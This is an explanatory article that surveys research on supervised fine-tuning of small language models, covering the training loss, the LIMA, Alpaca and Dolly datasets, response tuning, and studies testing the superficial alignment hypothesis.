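# What small language models learn from small instruction and alignment datasets

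## Small models, fine-tuning and the datasets involved

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first step in turning a base model into an assistant, continues the training on example prompts paired with example answers. One person can fine-tune a small model on a few thousand examples with one graphics card. It is less clear what a small model learns from so little data, partly because many of the controlled experiments used models with 7 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the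 network).

The term "small language model" has no agreed size range. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) uses it for models with about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, because one cloud graphics card can retrain every parameter at that scale. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses it for models with 1 to 3 billion. Here, a small model has roughly 100 million to 4 billion parameters, and a modest dataset has tens to about 50,000 prompt-answer pairs.

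### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed how GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, continued a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It wrote more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. It did this because OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of internet text, where a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, in which a request for a tiramisu recipe leads to a request for a cake recipe.

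A carefully worded prompt can often get a base model to answer a question, for instance by imitating a page on which answers follow questions. Fine-tuning makes that effort unnecessary. It can also make a large difference to readers, even with small models. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, OpenAI trained the smaller model with both SFT and reinforcement learning on people's rankings of outputs.

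Recent base models have often already seen instruction data during pre-training. Hugging Face, a company that publishes models and training software, describes in *SmolLM3* (2025) how it added instruction datasets to the last stage of pre-training for a 3-billion-parameter model. Bilibili, the Chinese video platform, trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model twice, the second time with all instruction-related data filtered out, to provide a control that few developers offer. When a recent small base model starts answering requests after training on a few hundred examples, its pre-training data may be partly responsible.

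### The loss

SFT uses the same objective as pre-training, next-token prediction, on different text. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the loss as a sum with one term for each answer token:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[-\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr]$$

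Here *p* is the probability the model currently gives the token at position *t*, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The sum equals minus the log of the probability of the whole answer, because logarithms turn products into sums. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower this sum.

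The training loss usually leaves out the prompt tokens. The model still conditions on the prompt but isn't trained to predict it, which makes sense if the model only needs to write answers.

During training, the model always predicts each target token from the example's own preceding text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. In use, every token it produces, including any mistake, becomes part of the text it continues.

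### One training example, step by step

The manual for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a fine-tuning program, gives a short example with the prompt "What color is the sky?" and the answer "It is blue."

First the program puts the pair into a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In a typical template, the user turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question, an end-of-turn token and another line break. The assistant turn follows, with the same opening marker, the word "assistant", a line break, the answer and a final end-of-turn token.

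The tokenizer then cuts this text into tokens and replaces each with a number. If every word, punctuation mark, line break and marker counts as one token, the sequence has nineteen: fourteen up to the line break after "assistant", four for the answer, and the end-of-turn token. (Real tokenizers may cut it a little differently.)

The program then masks the prompt so that it doesn't count toward the loss. It copies the sequence to make the list of targets and overwrites the fourteen prompt positions with −100, the code for excluding a position, which leaves five targets. It also shifts the targets by one place, so that it compares the model's prediction at the fourteenth token with "It", the prediction at "It" with "is", and so on. The probabilities below are invented to show how the loss adds up.

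| Text before the target | Target | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | It | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the prompt, "It" | is | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| the prompt, "It is" | blue | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the prompt, "It is blue" | . | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| the prompt, "It is blue." | end-of-turn token | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| | | **Total** | **6.17** |

Nearly half of this loss comes from the end token, which may have rarely or never appeared in such a place in the base model's training data. If training raises its probability to 0.9, the total loss falls to 3.28 without any change in the probabilities of the words. But in a 500-token answer, the end token is only one of 501 targets, and some small models fail to learn when to stop.

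Two settings can spoil the example without any error message. The first is the mask over the prompt, which is the default only when the dataset stores prompt and answer separately. If the dataset stores them as one list of messages, then unless the person running the program selects only the assistant's turns, the loss also covers the user's turn and the model is trained to write questions too. The second is the end token. Some base models come with a chat template whose end-of-turn token differs from the end token in the program's settings. Hugging Face gives the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as an example where the person running the program has to match them by hand so that answers end correctly.

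The wording of the template seems to matter much less. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" and reached the same conclusions, though their models had 7 billion parameters.

### Epochs, LoRA and teachers

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The number of parameter updates equals the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update). Fifteen epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of 32 come to about 470 updates, so many epochs on a small dataset can still add up to a fair amount of training.

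Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. For a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix *W*, LoRA of rank 8 learns a 2,048-by-8 matrix *B* and an 8-by-2,048 matrix *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* (up to a scaling factor). This means training 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million, or 0.8% as many. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) used rank 8 and found no substantial change at ranks between 2 and 32.

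*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes a typical small fine-tuning run. The run applied rank-8 LoRA to two base models of about 1 billion parameters, TinyLlama and Gemma 3, using 3,000 examples and 300 updates in batches of 32, or a little over three epochs. The examples were alignment data, which is data chosen to teach helpfulness, refusals, honesty or stated values. They were the preferred answers from a collection of paired replies about being helpful and harmless.

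A larger model often writes the answers in these datasets. It is called the teacher, and the smaller model trained on its answers is called the student. The student learns only from the teacher's text and doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters.

### Decoding and judging

A fine-tuned model still produces only probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

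The choice of decoding rule affects what an experiment can show. Hewitt and colleagues decoded greedily because they wanted to know when an answer had become the most likely continuation at each step. Hugging Face recommends a temperature of 0.6 for ordinary use of SmolLM3. A model that gets stuck repeating one span under one rule may not do so under the other, so results from different decoding rules need careful comparison.

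Researchers often score the text with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers or pick the better of two. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one model's answer over another's, so 50% means the two models are level. A win rate means little unless the other model is named. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 2.4% against an instruction-tuned version of itself.

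Language-model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on general requests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured 78% agreement between GPT-4 and crowd workers and 82% among the crowd workers, counting half a point when only one of the two called a tie. The sample was 50 comparisons, and a preference for an answer doesn't show that the answer is true.

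### LIMA, Alpaca and Dolly

Three public datasets recur in experiments on fine-tuning.

LIMA has 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens, which Zhou and colleagues selected or wrote for quality and variety. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for story writing. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an older collection of language tasks. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, written in the first person or scored below 10. Only 13 prompts ask for something harmful, and each is paired with a full or partial refusal.

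WikiHow supplies a fifth of LIMA's training pairs but about half of its answer tokens, because its answers average 1,811 tokens, against roughly 525 for Stack Exchange. A model trained on LIMA therefore gets a lot of practice at long how-to articles. Zhou and colleagues built the dataset to test what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pre-training and that alignment mainly teaches format and style.

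The Alpaca dataset has 52,000 instruction-answer pairs, which is large for a modest dataset, and a language model wrote nearly all of them. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 human-written pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar instructions and answer them, for under $500. The model fine-tuned on these pairs picked up text-davinci-003's style, including its brevity, and both typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT.

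Dolly (databricks-dolly-15k) has 15,000 instruction-response pairs written by people. According to Willison, in *Free Dolly*, the software company Databricks recruited 5,000 of its employees to help write them. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the tasks as brainstorming, classification, summarization, information extraction, free generation, and answering questions with or without a source passage. Part of Dolly's appeal was that its licence allows commercial use. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic use, and OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models.

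The original demonstrations of these three datasets did not use small models. LIMA's model had 65 billion parameters, Alpaca's had 7 billion and Dolly's had 12 billion. Ghosh and colleagues worked with all three datasets and included one model of 1.3 billion parameters, but their main results come from Llama 2 models of 7 billion and up.

### How much data developers use

Developers of current small models use much larger datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues say that modern SFT datasets contain millions of examples. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, Hugging Face combined 22 datasets into 1.8 billion tokens, about 2,400 times the size of LIMA, and trained on them for four epochs. It had already trained the model on about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, and it later added a round of preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

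*K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, reports a still larger SFT stage of 250 billion tokens for the 3.7-billion-parameter model. That stage came after reinforcement learning and reused the settings of an earlier training phase, so it has more in common with extended pre-training than with initial instruction tuning. Anyone comparing a home-made fine-tune with the official chat model of the same size is therefore also comparing amounts of training that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Model size alone does not determine the training method either, since the same developers skipped SFT for their 0.9-billion-parameter model.

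## What a thousand examples change in a model's behaviour

A base model that starts answering requests after training on 1,000 examples either learned the ability from those examples or already had it and learned to use it. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues argued that the ability is mostly present before fine-tuning, as are nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the web contains many kinds of writing, including helpful answers to questions, and fine-tuning steers the model toward writing such answers. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to do so.

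### The LIMA experiment

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on the 1,000 LIMA pairs, without any preference training. They collected answers to 300 new prompts from the resulting model, also called LIMA, and from five others. Crowd workers compared the answers two at a time and could say that neither was significantly better.

The crowd workers rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same 65-billion-parameter model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca pairs.

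These results describe assistants as of April 2023. The 43% includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The researchers generated the answers with a penalty on repeated tokens, which would partly hide any tendency to loop.

Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 excellent and six as failures. Most of the prompts resembled something in the training data, so they also graded answers to 20 prompts that did not. Nine of these answers were excellent and four failed, which is not much worse, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

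Their test of conversation is more direct evidence for the hypothesis. Every example in the original dataset has one question and one answer. In ten live conversations, the model trained on it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn conversations to the data and trained again from the base model. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to keep track of a discussion if it had no ability to do so before.

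Zhou and colleagues could also fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, but found training more stable with at least 2,000. Jha (2023), in *LIMIT*, similarly found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for the open models MPT-7B and MPT-30B to get good results, both on standard benchmarks and when another model graded their open-ended answers.

### Which tokens change

Good answers after a short training run are only indirect evidence of what the training changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model, Llama-2-7B, with its assistant version, Llama-2-7B-chat, token by token. They had the chat model write a full answer to a question using greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they gave the base model the same question and preceding text, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had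 chosen.

Across 1,000 questions, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and words that begin a refusal or a safety warning. For a question about dog breeds, "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size and weight were already the base model's first choices. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, tuned using only SFT, gave similar results.

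The two models disagreed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. This suggests that a base model can often continue a good answer that it would rarely start itself. Lin and colleagues used this by putting three carefully styled examples and some general instructions in the prompt, without any training. With that prompt, the base model Mistral-7B matched or beat its fine-tuned version in their evaluation.

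The 77.7% doesn't show how often the base model would have reached the same answer alone, because it always got the chat model's text to continue from. Nor does it show that the change in ability was small, since changing a few tokens can make a large difference. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

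*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5 with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Depending on the training method, the model's probabilities barely changed at 83% to 98% of token positions. When the team let the base model write but swapped in a small fraction of tokens from the trained model, its accuracy rose toward the trained model's. Swapping a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's output removed the gain.

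The team also tested SFT on the same base model and found that it changed many more positions, spread over the whole answer. Lin and colleagues found instead that the changes fade after the opening. The two studies used different measures and models, and the training content also differed, since the Qwen team studied long mathematical reasoning and Lin and colleagues studied ordinary requests.

### Training on answers without the questions

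Hewitt and colleagues asked how much of the fine-tuning data a model needs to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning could be teaching a model both what good answers look like and which answer belongs to which prompt. To separate the two, the researchers deleted every prompt from LIMA and left the user's turn empty, so the model was trained on a tiramisu recipe, for example, without the request for it. They call this response tuning.

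The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030-example version of LIMA. They used a separate set of 56 prompts to choose the number of epochs, between 5 and 20. An LLM judge compared each model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA. They corrected the comparison for the judge's preference for longer answers, repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

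The response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the base model. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Both response-tuned models stayed below 50%, so including prompts in the training data did help, but most of the improvement came without them.

Some LIMA answers begin by restating the question, so training on the answers alone might still have exposed the model to the prompts. The researchers found 99 such answers, had GPT-4 rewrite them without the restatement, and repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B. The win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

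They chose OLMo-7B to address another possible explanation, that the base model had already seen instruction data. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any in pre-training. But ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, and the model presumably learned to connect the two from those.

### The response-ranking test

If a base model already connects questions with their answers, it should be possible to see this before any fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested for it by taking two unrelated prompt-answer pairs from the Alpaca data and checking whether

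$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) > p(\text{other answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. For a request for a tiramisu recipe, for example, this checks whether the model gives the recipe a higher probability than an answer about, say, tax forms.

A model that ignored the prompt would pass half the time, because it would be equally likely to assign the higher probability to either answer. The base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, and the version fine-tuned on LIMA passed 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Fine-tuning didn't improve this ability in either model, and it may have slightly reduced it in Llama.

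A base model can pass the test and still not answer questions, because both probabilities in the test can be extremely small. For example, it might give the right recipe a probability a thousand times higher than the answer about tax forms, but still write a list of further requests because the list is more probable than either. Response tuning raises the probability of answers in general, so the right answer, which was already more probable than the wrong ones, can become the most probable response.

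The test is fairly easy because another answer picked at random is usually about a different topic. A model could pass by matching topics, even if it couldn't tell a correct recipe from a wrong one.

### Poems, school mathematics and chess

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned the same two models on prompts and responses from one kind of task at a time, which would be a poor guide to most requests. They compared these models with the ones trained on LIMA. The table gives win rates as percentages.

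| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMA answers without prompts | 1,030 | 43.3 | 43.7 |

Models trained on only one kind of text, whether code, mathematics, poems or recipes, all wrote ordinary prose or lists when asked how the US states got their names. The training did leave small traces. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists it was trained on, and the mathematics models tended to end their answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how that dataset marks a final answer. The mathematics model used the full style of its training data only when the prompt looked like a school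 mathematics problem.

The exception was a model trained on chess games, which replied to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because games start with one of very few moves, so the model becomes almost certain of its first token whatever the prompt. This would fit with Lin and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens matter most, but neither group tested the explanation directly.

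These win rates are well below 50%, and they don't measure whether the answers are true. In one answer about state names, the model wrongly derived "Kentucky" from a "Col. James Kent". The result shows only that narrow training gets a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that anyone who fine-tunes a model for a single task should test its safety as if it were a general chatbot, because it may well behave like one.

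### Three rules instead of training

If such different datasets all make a model follow instructions, the necessary change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand. They left Llama-2-7B's parameters alone and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small program with three rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

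Here *w* is a possible next token, *x* is the text so far, and *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the products over all tokens. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the new probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score *r*, and *p*_rules is proportional to e^*r*. A score of +1 therefore multiplies a token's probability by 2.7 before rescaling, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150.

The rules are as follows:

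- The end token gets a score of 15/250 for every token in the answer so far, so its score rises steadily from zero.
- Any token that has already appeared in the answer gets −1.5, which multiplies its probability by 0.22.
- Fifteen fixed tokens get a constant score. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model often used such words to begin a mistaken refusal. Characters from the chat template get −4, and list markers, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks get +1.

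The end-token rule is weak at the start of an answer and becomes very strong as the answer gets longer. Suppose the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.1% throughout (an invented figure) and the other rules have no effect. The end-token rule raises this probability to about 2% after 50 tokens, 29% after 100, 89% after 150, and over 99% after 200. In the experiment, every answer ended within 250 tokens.

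With all the rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the version fine-tuned on LIMA, about the same win rate as the model trained on school mathematics. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the end-token rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the word scores. These losses add up to 32 percentage points, but the rules together gained only 22, so each rule must depend partly on the others. For example, ending an answer at a sensible length helps little if the answer has already started to repeat itself.

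One of the three rules makes the model stop, and another keeps it from repeating itself. Neither concerns content, yet the model loses much of its advantage over the base model if either is removed. Still, the researchers adjusted the scores by hand on their 56 practice prompts, and they tried the rules only on Llama-2-7B. They say that only one of the three answers they print, on how to play kickball, is good.

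### What critics of the hypothesis measured

The LIMA comparisons and Hewitt and colleagues' win rates depend on judges' preferences, and critics have asked whether the hypothesis also holds for tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%.

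They then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers to these same problems, using the same instructions as Zhou and colleagues. It chose the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's less than 1% of the time, even though the LIMA model was wrong far more often, presumably because the LIMA model's answers read more like a chatbot's. The same bias could affect any win rate computed without checking whether the answers were correct, including those of Hewitt and colleagues. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

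Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. After about 100 examples, their models had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added data, up to the full 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no sudden levelling off.

The experiment counts against the practical version of the claim, that a small number of examples is enough to get nearly all the performance available. It can't rule out that the model had the mathematical ability all along and needed more examples to use it reliably.

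In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, and the last one turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything except this output layer in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, then trained it to match the probabilities of the official chat models. They reasoned that whatever the output layer can learn is a restyling of the text, because the layers that relate tokens to each other stay the same.

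Changing only this layer removed all the unsafe and toxic answers in the tests, as the chat models' full training had. On average it recovered 78% of the chat models' improvement in truthfulness and 58% of their improvement in school mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics accuracy was 3.7% before alignment, 14.0% with the new output layer and 23.0% for the full chat model.

In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The model with the new output layer began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The new layer got the model to work step by step, which is a matter of format and also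 helps with arithmetic, but it did not make the final addition reliable.

The example also shows that style is hard to separate from ability. A model that sets out its steps gets more problems right, so a change of style can look like a gain in reasoning. The chat models had also gone through far more training than a 1,000-example fine-tune, so the percentages describe a full commercial alignment process and don't measure how much of a small fine-tune is superficial.

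### The shortest program that adapts a model

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with something measurable, the length of a computer program. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

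$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target score when it can use the model. Without the model, a program that solves school mathematics problems written in English would presumably have to be very long. The hypothesis is then that, for many such difficult tasks, a short program is enough when it can use a pre-trained model.

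Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work. Some contain a prompt with a few examples, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and some contain the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. A program's length includes all of this material, but not the base model or standard software libraries.

The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text the model already expects takes up little space. In an ideal code, a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the token's SFT loss converted to bits. An answer with a loss of 6.17, like "It is blue." in the earlier example, would take about 9 bits.

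The 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. No base model scored above 29.6% without help. For instruction following, all the models reached their best scores with programs of little more than 1.25 megabytes.

This definition lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics. They accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that performance keeps improving with more data, and their definition accounts for it by allowing that a higher target score may need a longer program. They disagree with Chen and colleagues, arguing that there is no good reason to call only the output layer superficial. When they tried Chen and colleagues' method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others they had found.

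The definition sets no threshold, though. The researchers decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score it must reach, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is a matter of degree and no single result could refute it. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A 500-byte prompt counts as short even if someone had to try hundreds of others first.

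### Tests below 7 billion parameters

Hewitt and colleagues ran all their experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, and Lin and colleagues used models of the same size for their three token comparisons. A smaller model has learned less in pre-training, so a thousand examples may have less to bring out.

The most direct test at a smaller size is in An, Kim and Kim (2024), *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They developed response tuning independently and applied it to several models, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained with LoRA for ten epochs, decoded greedily, and had three university students rate answers to 805 prompts. The students rated an answer unacceptable if it was irrelevant, unclear, incomplete or badly repetitive. The table shows the percentage of unacceptable answers, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for comparison.

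| Training data | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 99 | 94 |
| LIMA, prompts and answers | 14 | 5 |
| LIMA, answers only | 17 | 8 |
| Dolly, prompts and answers | 7 | 3 |
| Dolly, answers only | 18 | 16 |
| Alpaca, prompts and answers | 8 | 1 |
| Alpaca, answers only | 13 | 5 |

The main finding holds at 2 billion parameters. Training on a thousand answers without their questions took the small model from almost no acceptable answers to 83%. The difference between 14% and 17% for LIMA could be due to chance. Since the students counted bad repetition as unacceptable, at most about one answer in six can have repeated itself badly, even with greedy decoding.

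The small model made more mistakes than the larger one with every dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA, it also gave about twice as many unacceptable answers as it did after training on Dolly or Alpaca, which are 15 and 52 times larger. An and colleagues suggest that larger models with more pre-training are better at processing instructions. They can't separate the effect of size from that of pre-training, because Google trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 2 trillion.

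It is also unclear what data Gemma 2 was pre-trained on, because Google has not published it. An and colleagues argue that the base model's failures make it unlikely that the data contained conversations in their chat template, but it could still have contained instruction data in another format. They avoided this problem by repeating the experiment on OLMo-7B, but at the larger size.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, on both instruction following and school mathematics. For instruction following, it reached its best score with a program of little more than a megabyte, as the larger models did. For mathematics, its accuracy levelled off at 58.4%, and only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model itself if each weight takes 16 bits, so the program in effect replaced the whole model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 reached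 its best mathematics score, 67.6%, with less than a megabyte. A shorter program for SmolLM3 may exist, but on this evidence the hypothesis fits the small model's instruction following much better than its mathematics.

Hugging Face's own post-training improved SmolLM3 more than any of these programs did. The finished assistant scored 82.8% in mathematics and 70.5% in instruction following, while the best scores the programs achieved with the base model were 58.4% and 49.6%. Hugging Face had included training data for both benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference.

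Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*) applied Lin and colleagues' token comparison to models of 1.5 billion parameters. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and checked how often smaller Qwen models would have chosen a different token. For the base and instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models, the rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30%, whereas disagreement between ordinary instruction-tuned models and base models fades as the answer continues.

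A third 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on reasoning data similar to the large model's, disagreed much less from the start, so size alone can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, although most of the differing tokens were still phrases like "wait" and "let me check", often at the start of a sentence. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the small models were continuing text a larger model had written, so their agreement with it doesn't show that they could have solved the problems themselves.

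## Models of GPT-2 size before and after fine-tuning

GPT-2 is a good base model for studying what fine-tuning adds, because it is small and old. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, as a model that could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary question answering, translation and summarization without training for those tasks. It was trained on web pages that predate ChatGPT by years, so it can't have picked up a chatbot's style from them, as a recent base model might. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that An and colleagues tested. GPT-2 medium has about 355 million.

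### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty data

For the Fudan University term paper *Exploration on Supervised-Finetuning on Small Language Models*, Yuankai Li fine-tuned GPT-2 small on MOSS-002, a collection of synthetic conversations with separate parts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Li trained all the parameters on the helpfulness part for six epochs, then trained the resulting model further on either the harmlessness or the honesty part.

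Li doesn't say how many examples each part has, but one checkpoint comes from training step 81,600, so the helpfulness part was probably fairly large.

To see whether the helpfulness model could follow instructions, Li picked tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Li left out the tasks that seemed too hard and tried three items from each of the rest. Rating the answers by hand, Li judged that the model understood the purpose of the task in 86.58% of cases and performed it correctly in 6.04%, which would fit 129 and 9 answers out of 149. For example, when the task was to unscramble a word, the model gave an answer in the right form, saying that "Ilpf" was a scrambled version of the English word "ilkpenny", but no such word exists.

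The gap between the two percentages is the most informative result in the paper, but the 86.58% is hard to interpret. Li gives no figure for the original GPT-2, so it isn't clear how much the training added. The figure also depends heavily on the rater's judgment of whether a wrong answer still shows an understanding of the task, and Li seems to have been the only rater.

Li also printed answers from the original model and the fine-tuned ones. The table shows short extracts.

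| Question | Original GPT-2 small | After helpfulness data | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people with mental illness crazy? | "I've had some people that were with delusions about everything." | "People with mental illness can experience a wide range of negative consequences." | Harmlessness data: "No, people with mental illness are not crazy." |
| What color is the sun when viewed from space? | "The lightest shade you can find is dark blue." | "The sun is a red hue" | Honesty data: "The sun when viewed from space is blue." |
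| What forbidden fruit did Adam and Eve eat? | "God does not forbid that a person eat those forbidden fruits" | "Adam and Eve were forbidden from eating any forbidden fruit" | Honesty data: "The fruit that Adam and Eve ate was meat." |

The original model continues the question about mental illness with a rambling personal story, and the question about the sun with what seems to be advice on lamps. The fine-tuned models all respond to the question. The model fine-tuned on the harmlessness data also tends to open tactfully, which Li counts as an improvement, but the rest of its answer is often poor. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it called the matter controversial and then said that a married man could be considered "an obstacle to marriage".

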